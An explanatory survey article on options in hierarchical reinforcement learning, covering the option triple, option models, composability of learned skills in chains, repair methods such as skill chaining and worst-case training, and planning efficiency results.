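# Options in reinforcement learning: composability, reuse and independence in hierarchical agents

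## Options and the decisions they create

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to behave from rewards. After each action, the agent observes its new situation and receives a numerical reward, and over many trials it shifts towards behaviour that brings higher rewards. In the standard setting, it makes a new choice at every time step. An option is a behaviour that the agent chooses once and then follows for many steps, such as driving to a given address. Hierarchical reinforcement learning is the study of agents that choose among such behaviours.

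Options are appealing for much the same reason as subroutines in programming, a comparison that *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) uses throughout its survey of the field. A programmer can call a working subroutine inside a longer program, reuse it in a different program, and rewrite its code without changing the rest. How far options share these advantages depends on where they may start, how they act and when they stop.

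### The decision problem underneath

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent picks an action in the current state, and the environment returns a reward and the next state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about a third as much.

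A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there on. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state. A backup applies this equation once to correct the estimate for a state from the estimates for its successors. Each backup carries information back only one step, so information about a reward hundreds of steps away takes hundreds of backups to reach the state.

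Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) gives a small example. A taxi drives on a 5-by-5 grid with a few walls. Four squares are labelled R, G, B and Y. A passenger waits at one of them and wants to go to one of them, and the episode ends on delivery. The taxi has six primitive actions, each lasting one time step: North, South, East, West, Pickup and Putdown. The reward is −1 for each action, an additional +20 for a delivery, and −10 for an illegal Pickup or Putdown. There are 500 states: 25 positions for the taxi, times 5 for the passenger (the four labelled squares and the taxi itself), times 4 destinations.

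The current standard software version of Taxi, maintained by the Farama Foundation, differs slightly from Dietterich's. Passengers never start at their own destination, so only 404 of the 500 states can occur. The step that delivers the passenger has a reward of +20, rather than Dietterich's total of +19, so a perfect episode scores one point more.

Dietterich divides the job into subtasks. Get drives to the passenger and picks them up, Put drives to the destination and sets them down, and both call Navigate(t), which drives to the labelled square t. (The MAXQ of his title splits the value of the whole task along the same lines.)

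### The option triple

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, asked for the smallest extension of this framework that would give behaviour lasting many steps a general treatment. Their answer was the option, a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- the initiation set I, which holds the states in which the agent may start the option;
- the policy π, which selects actions while the option runs;
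- the termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the running option stops there.

When the agent starts an option in some state of I, the policy π picks an action and the environment moves to a new state. The option then stops with the probability that β assigns to that state. If it doesn't stop, π picks the next action, and so on. The taxi's subtasks fit this form, with β equal to 1 in the stopping states and 0 everywhere else.

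| Option | May start when | Acts by | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate(R) | the taxi is anywhere but R (480 states) | driving the shortest way to R | the taxi is at R |
| Get | the passenger is waiting at a labelled square (400 states) | navigating to the passenger, then Pickup | the passenger is in the taxi |
| Put | the passenger is in the taxi (100 states) | navigating to the destination, then Putdown | the passenger is delivered |

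The initiation set saves work, because π only has to cover states within the option's range. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a robot docking with its battery charger. A hand-written controller might cover only the states in which the charger is in sight, and the option can stop whenever the robot loses sight of it. The triple does not include a goal. Each taxi option has one, but "drive about for twenty steps" is also an option if β may depend on the time since the option began. Sutton and colleagues allow for this with semi-Markov options, whose π and β may depend on everything that has happened since the option began, but on nothing earlier.

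A primitive action is also an option under this definition, one that can start wherever the action is available and always stops after one step. This lets the same equations cover both primitive actions and longer behaviours. From here on, "option" means a behaviour that lasts many steps, except where the formal definition matters.

The triple is still the standard definition, and Klissarov and colleagues build their survey on it. They report that papers seldom develop all three parts. Many methods let every option start anywhere and stop it after a fixed number of steps, which makes learning simpler but loses information about which option can sensibly follow which.

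### Why the result is a semi-Markov decision process

The simplest way to use an option library, the set of options available to an agent, is call-and-return, in which the agent runs each chosen option until it terminates before choosing another. The agent's rule for choosing options is called the high-level policy. A taxi with the options Get and Put makes two decisions per episode, while a flat agent, which has only primitive actions, makes one for every move.

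These decisions come at irregular intervals, so a Markov decision process no longer describes them directly. They fit a semi-Markov decision process instead, a generalisation in which an action may take a variable amount of time. Sutton and colleagues prove that any Markov decision process, together with any fixed set of options that the agent runs to termination, forms a semi-Markov decision process. Such a process needs a set of states, a set of actions, an expected discounted reward for each state-action pair, and a joint distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it. In the proof, the states carry over unchanged and the options take the place of the actions.

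Suppose option o starts in state s. The option's policy gives the probability of each first action, the environment gives the probability of each next state, and β gives the probability of stopping there. Multiplying these along a path gives the probability of the path. Adding up the probabilities of all paths that stop in s′ after exactly k steps gives the joint distribution of outcome and duration, and averaging the discounted rewards over the paths gives the expected reward. The calculation needs nothing from before the option started, because the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the option's choices depend at most on what has happened since it started. The state at each decision point is therefore enough to predict what any option will do next, so the standard planning and learning methods apply, with their guarantees of convergence.

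The theorem requires options to stay fixed and to run to their end, and both conditions often fail in practice. If the taxi is still learning to navigate while it learns when to call Navigate, the probabilities of Navigate's outcomes change while the high-level policy is learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) describes this as a long-standing source of instability and notes that some methods avoid it by freezing the lower level after pretraining. Klissarov and colleagues point out that an agent that runs each option to its end deliberates only once per option but cannot change course partway through. In the taxi domain, nothing unexpected happens on the road. If passengers could change their minds, a taxi under call-and-return would first drive all the way to the old address, unless its designer allowed interruption. Interruption means stopping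 an option before its own termination condition is met.

When an agent uses options, its choice of primitive action generally depends on which option is running as well as on the state. For example, an empty taxi in the middle of the grid goes one way under Navigate(R) and another under Navigate(B), and an observer who sees only the grid cannot tell which option is running.

### Option models and one backup

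To plan with an option the agent needs to know what the option will bring about, but not how. Two quantities are enough. The reward model is the expected discounted reward over the option's random duration k:

$$r(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} \,\big]$$

The transition model combines where the option ends with how long it takes:

$$p(s' \mid s,o) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(\text{stops in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps})$$

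Because of the factor γ^k these numbers don't add up to 1. Take an option that always ends in the same state, after two steps half the time and after four steps otherwise. With γ = 0.9 its entry for that state is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.656, or about 0.73. The missing 0.27 is the price of the delay. Once the discount sits inside the model, the Bellman equation over a set of options O has the same form as before and needs no separate γ:

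$$V^*_O(s) = \max_{o} \Big[\, r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o)\, V^*_O(s') \Big]$$

The maximum runs over the options that may start in s.

Dietterich calculates the value of a taxi state in which the passenger is at R and wants to go to B, and the taxi is one square south of R. Get takes two steps, North and Pickup, for a reward of −2. Put then takes seven moves and a Putdown, for a reward of −8 + 20 = 12, so the state after Get is worth 12. The starting state is worth −2 + 12 = 10.

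That calculation leaves out discounting. With γ = 0.9 the reward model of Get is −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, and its transition model puts 0.9² = 0.81 on the state where the taxi is at R with the passenger aboard. From there, the eight discounted costs of Put sum to about −5.70 and the fare, which arrives on the eighth step, is worth 20 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 9.57. The state after Get is therefore worth about 3.87. Only Get may start in the first state, so the maximum has a single candidate, and the backup reads:

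$$V(s) = -1.9 + 0.81 \times 3.87 \approx 1.24$$

Adding up the ten discounted rewards one at a time gives the same figure, but planning with option models carries value information across more steps in each sweep. If every estimate starts at zero and each sweep backs up every state once, a flat planner needs ten sweeps to compute this state's correct value, while a planner with the models of Get and Put needs only two.

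Sutton and colleagues showed the same effect on a grid of four rooms, where a move goes in the wrong direction a third of the time. They gave the agent eight hallway options, each of which takes it from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two exits. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with these options produced a complete optimal policy after two sweeps, whereas with primitive actions correct values spread from the goal by only one cell per sweep. They call this a particularly favourable case. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not solve the planning problem because none of them stops there. After they added primitive actions back, every cell had a close to correct value by the fourth sweep.

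An agent can also learn option values from experience, without a model. Its estimate Q(s,o) is the value of starting option o in state s. After o has run for k steps from s to s′ and collected the discounted reward r, the agent moves Q(s,o) a little towards r plus γ^k times the value of the best option in s′. In the four rooms, agents that learned this way with options reached the goal much sooner than the flat agent, even in the first episode. When the goal was in the middle of a room, though, the agent restricted to hallway options ended up performing worse than the flat agent.

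The hallway results follow from the fact that a policy over primitive actions can always do as well as any policy over options. Options therefore never raise the best achievable value, and a library without the primitive actions may lower it. Options can change how much effort it takes to find a good policy, but they don't always reduce it. Sutton and colleagues cite work by Hauskrecht and others in which extra options slowed planning when the initial estimates were optimistic. In the rooms experiments, the options were supplied in advance, with exact models for the planner, so the results are evidence about using good options and leave open how hard it is to acquire them.

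### Macros, chunks and goal-conditioned policies

The term "skill" is used loosely for several ideas related to options. One is the macro, a fixed list of primitive actions, such as North, North, Pickup, which the agent executes without checking the state between steps. This does no harm in the taxi problem, where actions have predictable results. In the four rooms, however, a five-move macro would go as planned only about 13% of the time, while an option reacts to each slip.

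An action chunk is a short sequence of actions that a policy generates anew from the current state and the agent executes without adjusting to the states it reaches along the way. Li and colleagues classify action chunking as a special case of hierarchical reinforcement learning. According to *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the later actions in a chunk stop fitting once the real states drift from those the policy implicitly predicted at the start.

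A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input, so one policy can cover Navigate(R), Navigate(G) and the rest. With rules for starting and stopping, it becomes a family of options, each identified by its goal.

### Composability, reusability and independence

Options are composable when the agent can combine them into a longer or new behaviour that works. For example, Get followed by Put delivers the passenger, because Get always stops in a state where Put can start.

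An option is reusable when what the agent learned for one task helps in another with little or no relearning. The agent can use Navigate(B) both to pick up a passenger at B and to drop one off there, and a courier could use it equally well on the same streets.

An option is independent when the agent can learn, run or change it without regard to the others. For example, the taxi can practise Navigate(Y) without changing what Navigate(R) does.

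These properties can conflict. Dietterich's method solves each subtask without regard to the context in which the taxi will use it. He says that this makes subtasks easier to share and reuse, but that the resulting policy may be worse than the best one the hierarchy allows. The problem doesn't appear in the taxi domain because driving carries the same penalty with or without a passenger. Suppose that one street is bumpy and carries an extra penalty only when the taxi has a passenger. The best route to B then depends on whether Get or Put called Navigate(B). A single Navigate(B) that ignores the passenger remains reusable and independent, but some of its routes are worse than they need to be. Separate versions for Get and Put would give better routes, but the agent would have twice as many to learn, and each would suit only one caller.

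Composability can also conflict with independence. Suppose a designer redefines Get to stop when the taxi reaches the passenger's square, without performing the Pickup. Get is now shorter and still works on its own. But Put can start only when the passenger is aboard, so it can no longer directly follow Get.

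## Composability: when one option can follow another

As Get and Put show, two options work reliably in sequence only if the later one succeeds from every state in which the earlier one can end. (An agent can also combine options by arithmetic or logic, but sequences are the basic case.) In a small grid, a designer can check this condition by listing the states. No such list exists for learned options on a robot arm, and guesses about where an option ends or succeeds are often wrong.

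### Preconditions and images

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, worked out what an agent has to represent in order to tell whether it can carry out a whole plan with certainty. It needs the precondition of each option, which is a name for the option's initiation set, and a way to compute images. The image of option o from a set of states X contains every state in which the agent might find itself after running o from somewhere in X:

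$$\mathrm{Im}(X,o) = \{\, s' \mid \Pr(s' \mid s,o) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in X \,\}$$

To test a plan, the agent checks that every state in which it might start is in the first option's initiation set. It then computes the image of this set of possible start states under that option, checks that the whole image lies inside the next option's initiation set, and continues in the same way to the end of the plan. The plan is feasible exactly when every check succeeds. Konidaris and colleagues treat the goal as an option that can start only in goal states, so the same test also shows whether the plan reaches the goal.

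In the taxi problem, Get can start in 400 states. Its image from those states has only 16 states, because the taxi always ends on one of four labelled squares with the passenger aboard, and there are four possible destinations. All 16 are in Put's initiation set, which has 100 states. Without the Pickup, Get's image also has 16 states, but the passenger is still waiting in all of them, so none is in Put's initiation set.

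A partial overlap between the image and the next initiation set is not enough. If Get performed the Pickup only most of the time, some of its end states would fall outside Put's initiation set, and the plan would fail whenever Get ended in one of them.

Images can be awkward to compute because they depend on where the option started. If an option takes the agent to the same small region from wherever it starts, the agent can replace all of the option's images with a single effect set, which holds every state in which the option can end. The agent then needs to check each ordered pair of options only once, and can store the results as a graph with an arrow from each option to those that can follow it. It can then plan by finding a path through the graph. This doesn't work for an option such as "walk through the door you are facing", which leads to different rooms from different places. Konidaris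 and colleagues suggest splitting such an option into one for each door.

Many options leave part of the state unchanged. The Get option, for example, changes the positions of the taxi and the passenger but not the destination. The image of such an option combines its effect on the variables it changes with whatever was already true of the others. Konidaris and colleagues built a representation of this kind by hand for a simulated playroom with 20 options and 33 continuous state features, and an ordinary planner then solved the problem in milliseconds.

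The theorem concerns whether the agent can start each option in turn. It guarantees success only if each initiation set excludes every state from which its option would fail. If a designer includes such a state, a plan can pass every check and still fail.

### How success rates multiply

Few learned options are certain to succeed, so Konidaris and colleagues also treat the probabilistic case, in which the agent uses distributions over states instead of sets and estimates a plan's chance of success. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) develops option models for a similar purpose. In its gridworld example, where the agent moves in the intended direction 80% of the time, a model gives the probability that the agent completes a goal or violates a constraint. Composing two such models gives one model for the whole sequence.

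For a chain of n options, the calculation is a product:

$$\Pr(\text{chain succeeds}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Here p_k is the probability that option k succeeds, given that all the earlier options did. A chain of ten options succeeds about 60% of the time if each has a 95% success rate, and about 90% of the time if each has a 99% success rate. A four-point improvement in each option, which might look minor in a test of one option, therefore cuts the chain's failure rate from about 40% to 10%. With twenty options, the chain succeeds about 36% of the time at 95% each and 82% of the time at 99% each.

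The formula is exact, but each option's success rate must be measured from the states in which the previous option leaves the agent. Developers normally measure it from the starting states used in the option's own training. An option that succeeds 99% of the time from those states may almost never succeed in a chain.

### Five options that should have fitted together

Meehan, Rademacher and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem with a simulated robot arm in *Composing Option Sequences by Adaptation*. They trained five options for moving a cup to a target: Reach, Grasp, Lift, Carry and Place. They made each option's termination set identical to the next option's initiation set. They trained each option separately until it passed a reward threshold, rewarding it for closing the distance to the cup or target and adding a bonus of 1,000 for meeting its termination condition.

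They then ran every sequence of two to five neighbouring options for 1,000 episodes. A run counted as a success if the last option met its termination condition. A run ended early if the arm collided with anything, the cup tipped over, or the cup strayed more than 0.4 metres from the table's edges.

The options mostly failed when run in sequence. Grasp followed by Lift was the only pair to succeed more than half the time, and Reach followed by Grasp never succeeded. No sequence of more than three options succeeded as much as 5% of the time. For comparison, five options that each succeeded 95% of the time from the states where they took over would complete the task in about 77% of runs.

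Meehan and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing connected options from composable ones. Two options are connected if the earlier one's termination set lies inside the later one's initiation set. The designer writes the conditions that define both sets. Composability, in their narrower sense, depends on what happened in training. An option's result set contains the states in which it actually ends, and its origin set contains the states from which it started in training. Two options are composable if the earlier one's result set lies inside the later one's origin set. Reach can leave the gripper in a pose that satisfies the written condition for Grasp but from which Grasp never started in training. When Meehan and colleagues plotted samples from Reach's result set and Grasp's origin set, the poses did not appear to match.

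This diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Meehan and colleagues leave measuring how success rises with the amount of overlap to future work. The origin set is also only a proxy for the states from which an option succeeds, because a policy may succeed from some starts it never practised and fail from some it did.

They tried three fixes. The origin method retrains the later option by running the earlier option first and then training the later one from wherever the arm ends up. The other two methods retrain the earlier option to end in a pose sampled from the later option's origin set. RM-Centroid picks the sample closest to the average position, and RM-Density picks the one with the most close neighbours. The earlier option receives its bonus only if it meets its usual termination condition and brings the gripper very close to the chosen pose.

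On pairs, the two methods that move the end pose matched or beat the origin method in every case except Carry and Place. On the full sequence of five, the origin method did best, and the other two did not scale.

Meehan and colleagues expected the origin method to need more training, because retraining an option also changes where it ends, so the next option needs retraining too, even if the two fitted together before. But the origin method usually needed the fewest training samples. They suspect this is because learning to reach one exact position and orientation is hard. The ranking is tentative because they tested only one arm and one task.

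### Skill chaining

An agent can avoid the mismatch by learning the options in an order that makes them fit together. Konidaris and Barto proposed a method for this, skill chaining, in 2009, and Bagaria and Konidaris adapted it to deep neural networks in 2020. Klissarov and colleagues describe the method and its later refinements.

The agent builds the chain backwards from the goal. It first learns an option that reaches the goal and estimates the states from which this option is likely to succeed. Those states become the option's initiation set. The agent then learns another option whose subgoal is to reach that set, and estimates where this one is likely to succeed. It keeps adding options until one of them covers the state in which the task begins. To solve the task, it runs the options in reverse order, starting with the one it learned last. Researchers often compare the options to funnels,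 because each takes in a wide range of states and brings the agent into the initiation set of the next.

Here the initiation set is something the agent learns from its own successes and failures, so a designer cannot make it too generous. Early versions used a classifier. States along successful runs served as positive examples and states along unsuccessful runs as negative ones. The classifier had to wait until an option finished before it could learn anything, and it lagged behind when the option's policy changed. Work by Bagaria and colleagues in 2023 replaced it with a value function that the agent can update after every step. If I(s,o) is the estimated probability that option o will reach its subgoal from state s, a step from s to s′ changes the estimate as follows:

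$$I(s,o) \leftarrow I(s,o) + \alpha\,\big[\, g(s') + (1-g(s'))\,I(s',o) - I(s,o) \,\big]$$

The function g is 1 if s′ satisfies the subgoal and 0 otherwise, and α is the step size. Suppose the estimate for s is 0.5 and the agent moves to a state that does not satisfy the subgoal and has an estimate of 0.8. With α = 0.1, the estimate for s rises to 0.53.

A low estimated chance of success may mean that the option fails from that state, or that the agent has hardly tried it there. In skill chaining, the agent uses an optimistic estimate when deciding whether to run an option, since trying it will produce new data. When the agent chooses a subgoal for the preceding option, it includes only states from which it is confident the later option will succeed. If every option in a chain of five starts where its true chance of success is at least 90%, the whole chain succeeds at least 59% of the time.

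The method needs a separate exploration policy or some demonstrations, because the agent has to reach the goal before it can work backwards from it. Each subgoal must also be a condition that the agent either meets or doesn't, which rules out tasks such as running as fast as possible. Finally, an option in the chain is meant to bring every state variable into the right range, which may be unnecessary or impossible in a room full of objects.

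Each option's goal is to reach the next option's initiation set, so the options fit together but also depend on one another. If retraining Lift changes the grips it succeeds from, Grasp's goal changes too. Once Grasp has adapted, it may succeed from different places, which would change Reach's goal as well. A change near the end of the chain can therefore spread back to the beginning. The options are also trained for only one goal and one order.

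### Practising from the previous option's end states

The origin method belongs to an older family of techniques in which each new option starts its training in states where the preceding one finished. Clegg and colleagues used this idea in 2018, under the name policy sequencing, in work on simulated dressing. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) test it in detail in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, using no human demonstrations at any stage.

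In the main task, a simulated arm had to pick up a cube and raise it by 10 centimetres. The researchers divided this into Reach, Grasp and Lift. Once Reach was reliable, they ran it 500 times, saved the complete state of the simulator at each success, and started Grasp's training from randomly chosen saved states. They prepared Lift's starting states in the same way, from successful runs of Grasp. Once Grasp had lined up the gripper, a short script closed it and made the first small lift.

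Nouri and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 15 times and tested each resulting chain on 30 new cube positions. The chain succeeded in 86% of the 450 runs. The rates for the separate options, each counted only over runs that got that far, multiply to this figure:

$$0.956 \times 0.912 \times 0.985 \approx 0.858$$

Tested separately, the three options had success rates of 0.978, 0.940 and 0.987, whose product predicts a success rate of 0.907 for the chain. The chain fell about five percentage points short of this. About two of those points come from Reach, which did slightly worse in the chain than alone even though no option precedes it. The other three or so could come from the hand-offs, but a difference that small could also be chance. Of the 64 failures, 38 occurred in Grasp, so improving Grasp would help this chain more than improving the hand-offs.

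Meehan and colleagues used the same simulation software and scored under 5% with longer sequences of separately trained options. The contrast is consistent with their diagnosis, but the arms, tasks and scripts differ too much for a controlled comparison.

The chain needed about 195,000 training steps in total. A flat agent needed about 292,000 on average in the 14 of 15 runs that met the training target, and it ended with a higher mean success rate, 0.914. But it was less dependable, as its worst run ended with a success rate of zero, while the worst chain succeeded two-thirds of the time. Nouri and colleagues note that the rewards, the limits on movement and the scripted parts all differed between the two, so the hierarchy may not have caused the whole difference.

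They then extended the task to stacking the cube on another one. They left Reach, Grasp and Lift unchanged and trained only a new option, Place, from states in which Lift had succeeded. The arm completed the lift in 385 of 450 runs, even with some retries allowed, and Place succeeded in 322 of those, so the arm stacked the cubes in 72% of all runs. Adding an option at the end of the chain therefore required no changes to the earlier options. Replacing one in the middle might require retraining the options after it, because they were trained from the old option's end states.

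Nouri and colleagues also tried a navigation task in which the options could follow each other almost by design. An agent had to cross a grid of four rooms using two options. GoTo walks to a given cell in the current room, and CrossDoor passes through a doorway. GoTo stops on the cell in front of the door, where CrossDoor always begins, and CrossDoor stops on the kind of cell from which GoTo was trained to start. With a hand-written plan for each layout, the agent reached the goal in 55.5% of runs on layouts it had never seen, after about 100,000 training steps. A flat agent given the same doorway coordinates reached the goal in 2% of runs after 500,000 steps, and only when the goal was in its starting room.

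Yet 55.5% is low for options that had to succeed in 95% of training episodes. The most distant room is two doorways away, so a direct plan calls at most five options. If each succeeds 95% of the time, all five will succeed 77% of the time. The options were probably less reliable in the new layouts than in training. GoTo was trained in only one room, and even when the previous option leaves the agent on the right cell, the walls and doors around it may differ from those in training.

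### Bridges and matched end states

A designer can connect two options without retraining them by adding a separate policy between them. Lee and colleagues introduced such transition policies in 2019. When one option ends, a transition policy moves the agent to a state from which the next option is likely to succeed. The options stay fixed, which preserves most of their independence, but the transition policy depends on the two options it connects.

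Yokoyama, Clegg and colleagues, in *Adaptive Skill Coordination for Robotic Mobile Manipulation*, took a related approach with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. They began with trained options for navigating, picking and placing, then added a policy that chooses which option to use and another that corrects the options when the robot perceives an unfamiliar situation. With Adaptive Skill Coordination, the robot moved objects successfully in 59 of 60 episodes in real buildings it had not seen before. When it ran the same options one after another, it succeeded in 44 of 60. Because both policies were added at once, we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from the corrections.

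In *OneDemo* (2026), the options follow a fixed order, and at each boundary between them a learned policy corrects the next option by deciding how long it should last and how to adjust its movement in space. The agent receives a reward only for completing the whole task, so success doesn't have to be defined for each option separately. However, the adjustments are specific to the sequence in which the agent learned them.

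*Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) points out that if an option ends badly enough, there may be no way to bridge from there to a good starting state for the next option. If Grasp has knocked the cup off the table, a bridge to Lift would have to recover the cup first.

T-STAR, which Lee and colleagues published in 2021, changes the earlier option instead. As Nouri and colleagues describe it, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish states where the earlier option ends from states where the later one should begin. The earlier option is rewarded for ending in states that the discriminator cannot distinguish from good starting states for the later one. Unlike RM-Centroid and RM-Density, this lets the option end in a range of states rather than one exact pose. SCaR, a 2024 extension by Chen and colleagues, adjusts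 both the earlier and the later option. Both methods need expert demonstrations to show what a good transition looks like, and both make an option's behaviour depend on the options before or after it.

### Training for the worst plan

All these repairs start from a known sequence or pair. Jothimurugan and colleagues wanted options that would work in any order. In one of their examples, a small racing car drives tracks made up of five kinds of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. If the option for a right turn is rewarded just for reaching the end of the segment, the car may complete the turn but end up close to a wall and facing it, which will make any next segment difficult.

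They treat training as a game. The agent controls the options, and an adversary picks the next subtask whenever one ends. The value of ending in state s is therefore the value under the worst possible continuation:

$$V_{\text{end}}(s) = \min_{\sigma} V(s,\sigma)$$

where V(s,σ) is the value of starting subtask σ from s. Suppose that a robot can leave a room through the left side of an exit or through the middle. Leaving on the left is worth 10 if the next turn is to the left, but only 2 if it is to the right. Leaving through the middle is worth 7 or 6. An option trained for a route that turns left next would use the left side. An option trained for the worst case uses the middle, because 6 is better than 2. It gives up three points on the left-turning route in exchange for working reasonably well on both.

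Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that a version of Q-learning converges to the best worst-case values when the numbers of states and actions are finite. For continuous problems they used neural networks, to which the proof does not apply. They tested these on sequences of up to 5 rooms and up to 25 track segments, using both random sequences and sequences selected by a search procedure to make the options fail. Their methods did better than the four alternatives they tried in both environments.

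One of those alternatives, which is directly relevant to the origin method, let every option practise from the states in which other options had left the robot, but rewarded each option only for its own subtask. It could not complete long sequences. In the rooms, for example, the robot sometimes left through the left half of an exit, which made the right-hand exit of the next room hard to reach. Practising from difficult starting states helps if the later option can learn to recover from them. Otherwise, the earlier option has to learn to end in a better state. Recovery seems to have been possible in the cup task, which would explain why the origin method did well there.

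Options trained for the worst case no longer depend on the order of the plan, but they still depend on the other options in the library. The designer has to fix the set of subtasks in advance, because a new kind of track segment, such as a hairpin, could change the worst continuation after every other segment.

The table shows what happens with each repair when a designer replaces Lift with a version that starts and ends in different poses, or wants to use the same options in a new order. The entries follow from how each method works; nobody has compared them all in a single experiment.

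| Repair | What needs retraining, besides Lift | What a new order requires |
|---|---|---|
| Later option practises from the earlier one's end states | Carry, then Place | retraining from the first changed hand-off onwards |
| Earlier option aims for a familiar starting pose | Grasp | a new target for each option with a new successor |
| Skill chaining | Grasp, then Reach | a new chain |
| Bridging policy | the bridges into Lift and Carry, but no options | possibly more training for the bridges |
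| Adversarial matching | Grasp, and also Carry if the method adjusts both sides | new matching for each new pair |
| Worst-case training | potentially every option that may come before Lift | nothing, if training allowed for that order |

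## What chains of options do for long tasks

A plan can fail at any hand-off between options, and preventing those failures takes extra training. Researchers accept the extra training because they expect chains of options to make long tasks easier to learn and plan. Whether the chains help depends on what makes long tasks hard.

### The horizon argument

The horizon of a task is the number of time steps over which the agent has to look ahead. When the horizon is long, value information has to pass through many steps from the goal back to the start. Until the agent finds a reward, it explores blindly, and random actions rarely take it far. Errors also accumulate when the agent builds a long prediction out of many short ones. An agent with options makes fewer decisions over the same horizon, which should reduce all three problems if the options suit the task.

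An agent walking down a long corridor might take 1,000 primitive actions and receive a reward only at the end. If each option covers 50 steps, the agent makes 20 decisions instead of 1,000. When all value estimates start at zero, one-step backups need about 1,000 sweeps to carry information from the goal to the start, while backups with exact option models need about 20. The agent may have to work out the options first, but if each option covers a separate stretch of corridor, the agent can work them all out at once in about 50 sweeps, for a total of about 70.

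The options also have to end in useful places. If the goal is 975 steps from the start, 19 options take the agent to step 950, and it needs primitive actions for the last 25. The planner then needs 44 sweeps, compared with 20 for a goal 1,000 steps away.

A flat agent can also spread information about the goal quickly, however. If it updates the states in order, starting next to the goal, a single sweep carries the information all the way back. Another method is to use multi-step returns, which update a state from the rewards of the next n steps plus the estimated value of the state reached after them. With n = 50, information travels 50 steps per update without options. An experiment that compares options only with one-step backups therefore can't show that options are necessary.

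Options help an agent explore by committing it to one behavior for many steps. An agent that steps left or right at random on a long line will typically be about √1,000 ≈ 32 steps from its starting point after 1,000 steps. If it instead picks a new random direction every 50 steps, the typical distance is 50 × √20 ≈ 224 steps. This helps if the reward is far away, but it can also carry the agent past a nearby reward.

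Whether chaining options reduces prediction errors depends on how accurate the option models are. Suppose a one-step model predicts the next state correctly 99.9% of the time. A chain of 1,000 such predictions is correct throughout only 37% of the time. If each option lasts 50 steps, 20 option predictions cover the same 1,000 steps, and with models that are 99% accurate, that chain is correct 82% of the time. But 50 one-step predictions in a row are correct about 95% of the time, so option models less than 95% accurate would make the long prediction worse.

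### When the theory promises a saving

Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, attribute one kind of efficiency gain to repeated structure within a task. They divide a Markov decision process into smaller ones and consider how many have the same reward and transition structure. An agent that exploits this repetition can apply what it learns in one copy to all the others. They prove a bound on how much reward such an agent loses while it learns, and give conditions under which planning with options built from this structure is both fast and close to optimal.

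Suppose a building has 100 rooms of 50 states each, but only four floor plans. A flat agent has to learn what to do in 5,000 states, while an agent that recognises the floor plans has to learn what to do in 200, plus how the rooms connect. If all 100 rooms were different, options could still reduce the number of sweeps, as in the corridor, but the agent would have to learn every room from scratch.

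Silver and Ciosek (2012), in *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, show how much faster planning can become when an agent builds options out of other options. When one option runs after another, their reward and transition models combine into those of a single option:

$$r(s,o_1o_2) = r(s,o_1) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o_1)\, r(s',o_2)$$

$$p(s'' \mid s,o_1o_2) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o_1)\, p(s'' \mid s',o_2)$$

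In the taxi example, the combined model of Get and Put has a reward of about 1.24 and gives a weight of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 to the state in which the passenger has arrived. The planner can treat this model as a single step and combine it with other models. Combining a model with itself doubles the number of steps it covers. Ten doublings cover 1,024 steps, so in the best case the corridor would need about ten rounds of planning.

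Silver and Ciosek's algorithm starts with the primitive actions and a list of subgoals, and builds one option model for each subgoal. In every iteration, it looks for the best way to continue from each state towards each subgoal, choosing among the primitive actions and all the option models built so far. It also decides where each option should stop. They prove that it converges to the best option model that the available actions allow for each subgoal.

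Silver and Ciosek tested their method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with a stack of discs and three pegs. The player moves one disc at a time, may never put a larger disc on a smaller one, and has to rebuild the stack on another peg. The shortest solution for 12 discs takes 4,095 moves. Each subgoal was to get one disc onto one peg, which gives 36 subgoals for 12 discs, plus the overall goal. They compared their method with a flat planner and with a two-level planner that builds option models from primitive actions, then plans with those models fixed. In a second version of the puzzle, a random legal move replaced the intended one with probability 0.4.

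| Planner | 12 discs: iterations | 12 discs: backups per state | 8 discs, random moves: iterations | 8 discs, random moves: backups per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4,096 | 4,096 | 763 | 10,059 |
| Two-level | 1,142 | 6,926 | 335 | 19,200 |
| Compositional | 13 | 272 | 54 | 6,858 |

When moves were predictable, each additional disc doubled the number of iterations the flat planner needed but added only one for the compositional planner. The puzzle suits this method unusually well, because moving 12 discs involves moving the top 11 out of the way and then back on top, which involves moving the top 10, and so on.

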